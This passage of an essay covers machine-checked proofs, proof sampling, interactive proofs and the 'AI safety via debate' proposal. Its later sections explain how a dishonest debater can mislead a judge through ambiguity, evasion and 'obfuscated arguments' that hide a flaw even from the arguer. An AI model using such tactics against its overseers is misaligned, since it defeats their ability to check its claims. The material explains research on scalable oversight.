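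The 11 mistakes are the more worrying result, because the reviewers were mathematicians, most of the theorems came from the easier end of the project's difficulty scale, and the people who wrote the statements weren't trying to deceive anyone. But the auditors had a good method, since the project asked them to prove or disprove special cases. If a statement fails in a simple case where the original theorem holds, that case proves the statement is wrong. Nobody has found another mismatch since the release. The 40 formal proofs are also somewhat reassuring, because they show that those statements are true, though a true statement can still be weaker than the paper's theorem.

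Similar errors have occurred in FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems written in Lean. By 2 October 2026 it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for statements that did not match their intended meaning. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but the error rate may differ because one statement may need several fixes and some errors may remain.

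### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can blow up. Its AI agents had produced a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines.

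The official description of the problem, written in 2000, offers several ways to solve it. One of them, option C, lets the solver choose an external force that acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts want to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Within two weeks, three mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a specially contrived force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not.

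Liu reports another dispute, over whether the formal statement matches the informal claim. Mathematicians can disagree about this because they use several definitions of a "solution" to equations like these, and Browning and colleagues found that papers do not always make clear which one they use. The choice matters especially for a theorem that no solution exists. The stricter the definition, the fewer candidates the proof has to rule out, so an overly strict definition makes the theorem easier to prove. The kernel would accept a valid proof whichever definition was used.

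These disputes can arise even if nobody has made a logical error. The critics who wanted a theorem without a force accept that OpenAI proved something, but question whether it proved the right theorem. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a later BBC report, humans have not yet verified OpenAI's proof with the same confidence as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

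On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up without an external force. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had checked the proof independently, and outsiders could not verify all of it because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released its numerical part.

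### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with its model Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

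Here the formal statement was much less open to dispute because it existed before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The hypothesis, as stated there, is that any complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even integer.

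The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an artificial one, and the exclusion keeps it out of the theorem without weakening the result. The reader then mainly has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which other people had reviewed and used independently of Alpöge's proof.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that he had compiled all 175,187 files by the next day and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, as did nanoda, an independent kernel, which checked about 1.5 million definitions and lemmas. Also on 21 November, two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s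 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that they used two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

Anthropic made its stock-market debut that same week, but this is much less reason to distrust its employee's proof than it would be for a conventional paper, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it as a proof of the same theorems.

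The Clay Mathematics Institute still has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from a "pre-AI era".

### A proof that nobody understands

Alpöge admits that he released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called this "completely outrageous" in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that he does not yet understand the proof, but that the computer checks arguments much more strictly than he does, so one that passes will very probably satisfy him too.

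Mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. William Thurston argued in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, complains that mathematicians have learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the new AI work and compares it to strip-mining.

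People can learn from a proof they understand even if it is wrong, as Kempe's was. Heawood, who found the error, understood Kempe's method well enough to adapt it into a correct proof that five colours are enough for any map. Appel and Haken's proof for four colours, almost a century after Kempe's, also built on his ideas. Someone who knows only that a kernel accepted a proof knows that one statement is true, but can't say whether the same method would settle a related question.

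This loss may be temporary. With AI help, Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft that explains the proof in more traditional terms, although it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note that, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), sets out the central idea without the computational detail. People working on such explanations have an advantage over Kempe's readers because they already know the theorem is true.

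### Premises that no kernel can test

An argument that a town should close an old bridge might have four premises: the steel has lost a fifth of its thickness, a bridge in this condition might collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, such lorries use the bridge, and a council ought to close any bridge that might collapse. Someone could write all four in Lean, and Lean's kernel could confirm that the conclusion follows from them.

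The kernel could not confirm that the steel has lost a fifth of its thickness, because someone has to measure that with a gauge. It could not confirm what a council ought to do, either. If the arguer replaced the last premise with the principle that a council ought to keep every bridge open until it fails, the kernel would also accept a proof of the opposite conclusion.

The word "might" causes a different problem, because any bridge might collapse. The translator has to choose an exact threshold, such as a chance of more than one in 10,000 each year. The theorem is then about that threshold, and only the council can say whether it is what they meant.

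Contradictory premises are another danger, because anything follows from a contradiction. If no bridge could satisfy all the premises at once, the kernel would accept a proof of any conclusion. The checker can guard against this by asking for one example that satisfies them all, which would show that they are consistent.

Formalising an everyday argument is still useful because it forces the arguer to write down every premise. The machine checks the reasoning, so the human checker only has to read the premises and definitions. But an arguer who wants to deceive will put the flaw in those, and the human checker must again rely on reading to find it. For example, a checker who doubts the figure given for a bridge's steel must measure the bridge or ask the arguer where the figure came from.

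## Checking a sample of steps and questioning the author

A checker who cannot test every step can test some of them and hope they represent the rest. Auditors do this when they check a hundred invoices from a company's files. How well sampling works depends mainly on how many steps are wrong.

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the checker examines 100 at random. If 5% of the steps are wrong, the checker finds an error 99.4% of the time, because the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If only one step is wrong, the checker finds it 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong step, the checker has to examine 95% of the steps. The combinatorics theorem that the AI system Danus proved rests on 499 accepted claims. If one of them were false, a mathematician who checked 50 at random would find it about 10% of the time.

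If a dishonest arguer has to finish the argument before the checker picks steps at random, the arguer cannot hide a flaw in a step they know the checker will skip. But the checker still has to recognise the flaw after picking the step that contains it.

### Conclusions that survive a few mistakes

Sampling works for arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. Suppose an arguer sorts 10,000 customer complaints, finds that 6,000 of them concern late delivery, and concludes that most do. The conclusion is false only if the arguer misread at least 1,000 complaints, or 10% of the total. A checker who rereads 100 at random would miss all of these mistakes less than once in 37,000 attempts. If the arguer had counted 5,001 complaints about late delivery, a single misreading could overturn the conclusion, and the same sample would be almost useless.

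Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. Suppose the result can change only when more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. If wrong answers have changed the result, a checker who tests 2/ε answers at random (20 answers when ε is 10%) has at most a 14% chance of finding none of the wrong ones, and can reduce this chance by testing more.

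They argue that any task relying on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and a result that one person's mistake can change does not mean much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest rephrasing each question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with an example that shows how much this assumes. An AI system writes a long legal contract, and every passage has to be correct. The example comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which mentions that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A single wrong clause changes the answer to "is every clause right?" Asking five lawyers about each clause protects against one lawyer's slip, but somebody still has to ask about every clause. A majority vote also fails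 when the voters share a weakness, as the eleven AI models did when they all missed the same 72 issues. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust, and they have not yet tested their method in an experiment.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

Most mathematical proofs are like the contract, since one wrong step can ruin them. But computer scientists have found a way to make formal proofs checkable by sampling. Several researchers proved this result, called the *PCP theorem* after "probabilistically checkable proof", in the early 1990s.

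Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, explains what the PCP theorem adds to an older theorem by the computer scientist Stephen Cook. Cook's method turns a claim such as "this statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines" into a long list of constraints on true-or-false variables. A typical constraint is "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". If the claim is true, some setting of the variables satisfies every constraint. If the claim is false, no setting does, but a setting that satisfies all but one is always easy to find. An arguer could therefore defend a false claim with one error among millions of constraints, and a small sample would almost certainly miss it.

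The PCP theorem provides a different list of constraints. A true claim still has a setting that satisfies all of them, but for a false claim every setting breaks at least a fixed fraction, however long the proof is. If that fraction were 1%, a checker who sampled 300 constraints would catch a false claim 95% of the time, whether the proof was one page long or 17 million lines.

A small example shows how rewriting can spread an error. Take the three bits 1, 0, 1. There are eight ways to choose some, all or none of them. For each choice, write 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Changing the middle bit changes the entry for every choice that includes it, which is four of the eight. In general, the tables for any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their entries, so an entry picked at random has an even chance of exposing the difference. These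 tables double in length with every extra bit, so the proof of the PCP theorem combines them with shorter codes to keep the rewritten proof to at most a fixed power of the original length. An arguer could also write down a table that doesn't encode any string, so the checker needs a way to test for that while reading very little.

The tutorial notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describe a version by the computer scientist Johan Håstad in which the checker reads only three bits of the rewritten proof. The checker accepts a false claim with probability at most ½ + ε and a true one with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is any small number that the designer chooses beforehand. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the checker repeats the test twenty times, reading 60 bits in all. A false claim then passes all twenty tests about once in a million attempts, while a true claim fails at least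 one test about 2% of the time, which is the trade-off for reading so few bits.

The arguer needs a complete formal proof before the rewriting can begin. The arguer also has to commit to every bit before the checker chooses which ones to read, because otherwise the arguer could make up bits that pass the check. As with a Lean proof, the checker still has to read the formal statement.

Nobody knows how to do the same for ordinary prose. The rewriting works because the rules of a formal language are exact enough to become constraints on individual bits. No such rule governs the step from "this bridge might collapse" to "the council ought to close it". A dishonest author can therefore write a long essay in which every sentence is true except one bad premise.

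The first rewritten proofs were far too long to use. Cryptographers have since developed short proofs of a related kind, and Chen and colleagues note that these are already widely used in practice.

### Graphs and a secret coin

A checker who can question the arguer can also confirm some claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. A *graph* is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. That renumbering is a certificate that they are isomorphic. To show that they are not, the arguer has to establish that no renumbering works, and 20 dots can be renumbered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways.

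Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published an interactive proof of this claim in 1991, when nobody knew an efficient proof of the ordinary kind. It works as follows:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker renumbers the dots of that graph at random and sends the result to the arguer.
3. The arguer has to say which of the two graphs it came from.
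4. The checker compares the answer with the coin, and then repeats the test with a new coin and a new renumbering.

Suppose the first graph is a hexagon and the second is two separate triangles. The coin selects the triangles, and the checker renumbers the dots and gives the arguer the lines 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–3, 2–5 and 3–5. Starting at dot 1, the arguer follows the lines to 4, then to 6, then back to 1. Returning to the start took three lines, and in a hexagon it would take six, so the arguer correctly answers "triangles". With thousands of dots the arguer's task may be extremely hard, but the checker still only has to renumber the dots.

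Suppose the arguer falsely claims that two graphs differ when both are hexagons with different numbering. There are 60 ways to draw a hexagon on six numbered dots. After a random renumbering, each is equally likely, whichever graph the checker started from. The arguer therefore cannot tell how the coin landed and guesses right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

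This procedure has the two properties an interactive proof must have. It is *complete*, because an honest arguer with enough computing power can get a true claim accepted. It is *sound*, because a false claim is very unlikely to pass, whatever the arguer does. The checker learns nothing about why the graphs differ, because each correct answer only repeats the result of a coin toss that the checker already knew.

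The same test works for some claims outside mathematics. If a taster claims to be able to tell two wines apart, a person who tastes no difference can test the claim by secretly choosing which wine to pour, twenty times. A taster who is right every time can almost certainly distinguish the wines, but might be doing so by the temperature of the glass rather than by taste. The test also applies only to claims that two things differ, and very few arguments are about that.

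### Checking that there are no exceptions

The most general result of this kind is IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a checker can confirm a "yes" by questioning an arguer, as with the graphs. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, proved in 1992 that the two classes are the same, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

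PSPACE contains many questions that seem to have no short certificate, such as whether the first player can force a win within 50 moves in a game like chess. To write out a winning strategy, the arguer would need to give a reply to every defence. If the opponent has 30 legal moves on each turn, there are more than 10⁷³ sequences of defences. PSPACE also contains claims that something has no exceptions, and the claim that an argument has no flaw has the same form.

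The main technique is called the sum-check protocol. Suppose the arguer falsely claims that "*x* or *y*" is true in all four cases, where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 in the three cases where "*x* or *y*" is true, and 0 when both letters are 0. The arguer is therefore claiming that its four values add up to 4, when they add up to 3. Both parties do their arithmetic using remainders after division by 101.

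1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is *x* + 1, but its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3, which would expose the arguer at once. The arguer sends 2*x* + 1 instead, whose values add up to 4.
2. The checker picks a random *x* between 0 and 100, say 37. The arguer's formula gives 75, while the true one gives 38. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so only one choice of *x* in 101 would have let the lie pass.
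3. The arguer now has to defend 75 as the sum over *y* when *x* is 37, and sends the formula 37 + *y*. Its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 are 37 and 38, which do add up to 75.
4. The checker picks a random *y*, say 12, and works out *x* + *y* − *xy* directly. This is 37 + 12 − 444 = −395, which leaves a remainder of 9. The arguer's formula gives 49, so the checker rejects the claim.

The arguer had at most a 2% chance of going undetected, and the checker can make that chance as small as it likes by replacing 101 with a larger number. With two variables, this method takes more work than trying the four cases. But each further variable doubles the number of cases and adds only one round, so 60 variables give more than 10¹⁸ cases and 60 rounds. More complicated claims lead to curves instead of straight lines. Two different curves of this kind can meet at a few more points, but still at very few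 compared with the range from which the checker chooses. Shamir extended the method to questions such as the one about the game, in which "there is a move" and "for every reply" alternate.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The claim must be formal, because otherwise there is no expression to evaluate at 37 and 12. The arguer must also be unable to foresee the checker's random choices, because an arguer who knew in advance that *x* would be 37 could send a false formula that is correct at 37. In the graph protocol, the coin must stay secret even after the checker has tossed it. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that a checker can replace any such protocol with one in which the arguer sees each random choice as soon as the checker makes it.

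The theorem also assumes that the honest arguer has unlimited computing power. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an honest arguer in the original protocols needs time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *S* log *S*, where *S* is the memory the computation uses. For 100 bits of memory, ignoring constant factors, that is about 2⁶⁶⁴ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An arguer who cannot do this work cannot get a true claim accepted, so a shortage of computing power causes false alarms but does not affect soundness.

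### Arguers with limited computing power

Computer scientists had nicknamed the all-powerful arguer Merlin. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) replaced him with a "muggle", the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic. Their protocol is meant for a client who pays a server to run a long computation and wants to be sure of the result without repeating the work. The honest arguer's running time is at most a fixed power of the time the computation itself takes. Computer scientists call such an interactive proof *doubly efficient*, because both parties can run their parts in a practical amount of time.

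The checker's time depends on the length of the input and on the *depth* of the computation, which is the number of stages that must happen one after another. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, but a machine with enough processors could do them all at once and then add up the products in pairs in ten more stages. The checker therefore does little more than read the two million numbers in the tables. In the Lucas–Lehmer test, by contrast, each term depends on the one before, so almost all of the calculation must be done in sequence and the checker saves much less time.

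Deep computations required another approach, and Chen, Hong and colleagues describe one that goes back to 2016. The arguer records the contents of the computer's memory at regular intervals, which divides one claim about a long computation into many claims about short stretches of it. If the final result is wrong, at least one stretch must be wrong. But if only one is wrong, a small sample would probably miss it, as with the one bad step in 10,000. So the arguer must also send checksums, which are short numbers calculated from all the records together. The checker then asks questions about the checksums, adding constraints that a dishonest arguer cannot meet without making false claims about many of the stretches. The checker can then sample a few stretches, divide them into shorter ones and repeat the process until they are short enough to check directly.

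In their version, the checker's time grows at most as a fixed power of the memory used and of 2 to the power √(log *T*), where *T* is the number of steps. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the second of these is only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This allows doubly efficient proofs for longer computations than before, but not yet for everything in PSPACE. The result describes how fast the work grows, and is still some way from a practical program.

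### What the checker learns from a rejection

In the sum-check example, the claim fails when *x* and *y* are both 0, but the checker exposed it at *x* = 37 and *y* = 12. Those numbers are not truth values, so they are not among the cases the claim covers. The checker has learned that an exception exists but not where it is, just as Lucas knew that his number was composite but not what its factors were. Likewise, in the graph protocol, a wrong answer about the coin does not show the checker how to renumber one graph into the other.

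A rejection therefore gives very little help to an honest arguer who made a mistake. Ordinary sampling helps more, because a checker who finds a wrong step can point to it.

These protocols also test only the claim, not the arguer's reasons for believing it. Kempe, for example, had a flawed argument for a true theorem. An arguer who believed the theorem because of that argument would still pass if they could answer every question correctly by other means.

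The protocols constrain arguers of any strength. When a person reads an argument, the miss rate can rise as the arguer gets better at choosing errors that this reader will overlook. In the sum-check protocol, no arguer can make two different straight lines meet twice, so the 2% limit is the same however capable the arguer is. The checker must use random numbers that the arguer cannot predict, follow the procedure without mistakes and start from the right formal statement, but doesn't have to understand the arguer's strategy or motives.

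Some cryptographic methods that take less computation have a weaker guarantee, which covers only arguers who cannot break a particular code. A sufficiently capable arguer might break the code and get a false claim accepted.

### Questions that only a person can answer

Many arguments depend on questions that no formula can answer, such as whether a clause is fair or a photograph shows a crack. Computer scientists model this by letting the arguer and the checker consult a "black box", which answers questions without revealing how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that with a black box, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not hold in general.

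In the last step of the sum-check example, the checker evaluated *x* + *y* − *xy* at 37 and 12. A lawyer can judge whether a clause is fair given that a certain fact is true or given that it is false, but not given that the fact has the value 37. Without that final evaluation, the checker has nothing to compare the arguer's formulas with.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can avoid this problem in every case. As Chen, Kalai and Xi explain the idea, a result may depend on many black-box answers, all of which must be right. The checker then has to check them all, because a sample is likely to miss a single wrong answer, just as it is likely to miss one bad step in 10,000.

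Chen, Kalai and Xi overcame this obstacle for robust computations. The arguer carries out the computation, records every question to the black box with its answer, and sends the checker a short code calculated from the record. The code makes it practically impossible to change the record later without detection. The arguer then uses a cryptographic protocol to convince the checker that some record matches the code and leads, by the rules of the computation, to the claimed result. The checker then picks a few entries at random, asks the arguer to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the black box. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the sample will probably include one. If fewer are false, the result is still right because the computation is robust.

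They also consider a black box that behaves like a simple polynomial and so has a value everywhere, including at 37. In that case, one random question is enough. There is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to behave like this, and they present the result as a first step towards handling judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

Even in the robust case, the checker needs a written description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. An experienced doctor who reaches a diagnosis without being able to explain how provides no such description. Chen, Kalai and Xi say that handling tasks people do not know how to do is an open problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the written description but dropped the robustness requirement, which they could do only by giving the arguer an opponent.

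## Bringing in an opponent, and the obfuscated-arguments problem

A checker can give the arguer an opponent of equal ability, who searches for the flaw so that the checker only has to confirm it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay from 2024, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power over New York by drafting laws. A few key phrases in those laws gave him more authority than the legislators who passed them realised. An equally skilled lawyer opposing him could have pointed those phrases out.

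Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed doing this with AI systems. Two equally capable systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The researchers hoped that training systems this way would teach them to be honest, because in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regarded this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

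### Attacking one subclaim at a time

Their informal example is about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows a single line of argument and never sees the full list of reasons for and against each place.

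Counting prime numbers shows the procedure more exactly. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose the arguer claims there are 173.

1. The arguer has to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. The two numbers must add up to 173, so at least one is false. The arguer gives 97 for the numbers up to 512, which is right, and 76 for the rest, where the true number is 75.
2. The opponent attacks the second half. The arguer now has to divide 76 between two quarters, and gives 38 for the numbers from 513 to 768, which is right, and 38 for those from 769 to 1,024, where there are 37.
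3. The opponent attacks the last quarter, and they continue in this way. Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds only one number is left, say 1,001, and the arguer is claiming that it is prime.
4. The judge tests 1,001, finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13, and decides against the arguer.

The judge added two numbers in each round and tested one number at the end. A checker who tested one number at random would find the false claim about the number 1,001 only once in 1,024 attempts on average, but the opponent leads the judge straight to it. Counting the primes up to 2⁶⁰, which is more than 10¹⁸, would take only 60 rounds. If the arguer's total and all its parts are right, the opponent has nothing false to attack and loses.

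The opponent needs to refute only one subclaim, because the conclusion depends on all of them. This differs from competitive debating between people, where debaters lose credit for any opposing point they leave unanswered. The two sides must be about equally strong, since a much stronger arguer could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by having a system debate a copy of itself.

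The researchers also consider a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The critic claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the two sides argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference. The judge may not know what the words in it mean, but can still see whether the last line follows from the lines both sides accept. The critic cannot keep moving to new objections, because the claim was about the *first* mistake. The researchers expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could sneak in a statement that only looks logical.

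### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

Irving and colleagues studied how much a debate could settle in theory by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Without a debate, the program can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. If one debater may make one statement, the program can check that statement as a certificate, which lets it settle any question in NP. If an opponent may then reply, it can settle questions of the form "is there a statement to which no reply is good enough?" Each further statement adds another "is there" or "for every" to the questions it can settle. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the question's length, a debate between perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE.

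A checker can also settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single arguer, but only if the checker can evaluate a formula. In the debate about primes, the judge had to answer only ordinary questions, such as whether 1,001 is prime, so a person could be the judge.

Statements in a debate are short, so they are often ambiguous. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates between people in which one debater argued that when the air bubble in a floating iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub it floats in overflows. If "the iceberg" includes the bubble, it does not displace more water. If it means only the ice, it does, but the tub need not overflow. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack.

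The researchers' remedy is *cross-examination*, in which the opponent may question a copy of the arguer saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which point later came under attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is convenient. An AI system can be copied this way, but for human debaters the researchers suggested questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

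Barnes and colleagues report that, in theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP resembles NP, but its certificates may be exponentially long, so a question of 100 letters might need a certificate of 2¹⁰⁰ letters. Suppose a short rule describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ dots, some of them joined by lines, and the arguer claims that the dots can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined dots match. The certificate lists a colour for every dot, which no judge could read. The opponent asks one copy of the arguer for the colour of one dot, and another copy for the colour of a dot joined to it. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so they have to answer as though the arguer had written down a complete colouring. If the claim is false, every colouring gives some pair of joined dots the same colour, and the opponent asks about that pair.

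Neither result establishes how much of the debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits. In its method, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other names one step as wrong. With a million steps, the name takes about 20 bits. The judge reads the name and three more bits, which are the result of that step and the two values it came from.

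The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, one of them writes out the steps by which the judge would reach a verdict, and the other names a step that is wrong. The judge therefore has to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The questions that a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short hint for each length of question. In the paper's example, a judge needs to read about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. This assumes that the judge's own computation takes about a million steps. If it took a million cubed, naming a step would still take only 60 bits.

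This third result assumes as much about the debaters as the first two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe them as "all-powerful" and list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Both debaters must also know in advance exactly how the judge will reach a verdict. So the judge can read 23 bits only because someone else has already found which 23 matter. The opponent also knew which half held the false count in the debate about primes, and which of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ lines to ask about in the debate about colours.

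### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and colleagues ran their experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One was assigned to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. Many of the problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

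Free-text debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The researchers then required each side to make two to four claims in 250 characters, let the other side object, and started a new round about one of the objections. The last round decided the debate. They added cross-examination when they saw how much debaters could gain from ambiguity.

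One difficulty remained after all these changes. Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a problem about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle (fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster) to argue that one pipe would have higher pressure and so squirt water farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

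She had detected a flaw without locating it, as Lucas did with 2⁶⁷ − 1. A judge might still have preferred the short, convincing argument about perpetual motion. But the researchers wanted judges to settle one small question rather than compare the overall strength of two arguments, because that comparison gets harder as the subject moves further beyond the judges' understanding. The rules at the time treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

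### The obfuscated-arguments problem

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often exploit this rule on purpose, using what are now called *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments in which only a few steps are wrong. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest side can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, so any attack it makes is a guess.

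Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two very large primes. Nobody has published the primes. The honest debater says that the number is composite, and supports this with a test like Lucas's and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it is prime, and gives two subclaims:

1. It has no prime factor below some number *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.

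The dishonest debater chooses *X* so that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but is supposed to be unable to tell which without factoring the number.

Taken literally, this version has a loophole that lets the honest debater name a false subclaim at once. A composite number like this has one factor below its square root and one above it. If *X* is below the square root, the larger factor makes the second subclaim false, and if *X* is above it, the smaller factor makes the first one false. The dishonest debater can close the loophole by discussing only possible factors up to the square root, because a number with no factor in that range is prime.

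Cole's number is an example. Suppose that in 1900 somebody had claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime because it had no factor up to 400 million, and none from there to its square root, about 12.1 billion. Anyone who trusted Lucas would have known that one of the two subclaims was false. To say which, they would have needed to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, and nobody did until Cole found 193,707,721. An opponent who guessed would have had an even chance of picking the false half in each round, and would have guessed right twenty times in a row in about one debate in a million. In all the others, the judge would check a true statement and decide for the wrong side.

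The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest side, claiming that its proof about the primality test contains a mistake nobody has located. Barnes and Christiano concede that this would not work here. The proof is short enough that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, and a commenter asked why the judge could not check all of it. Barnes and Christiano used the example because it is clear, and thought that arguments about physics posed the real problem.

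### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that can produce an argument for any false claim *F* without a hard problem from cryptography. The arguer picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and that both think is about 50% likely, for example that a very distant decimal digit of π is odd. The arguer then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*.

In logic, "*A* implies *F*" is false only if *A* is true and *F* is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, the first if the digit is even and the second if it is odd, but nobody knows which one it is.

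The arguer can then split each claim in the same way. To defend *A*, the arguer picks another unsettled statement, *B*, and claims both that *B* implies *A* and that, if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. If *A* is true, both claims are true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. Splitting "*A* implies *F*" in the same way gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false. Each claim looks 99.9% likely to be true, even though the argument as a whole is certainly wrong.

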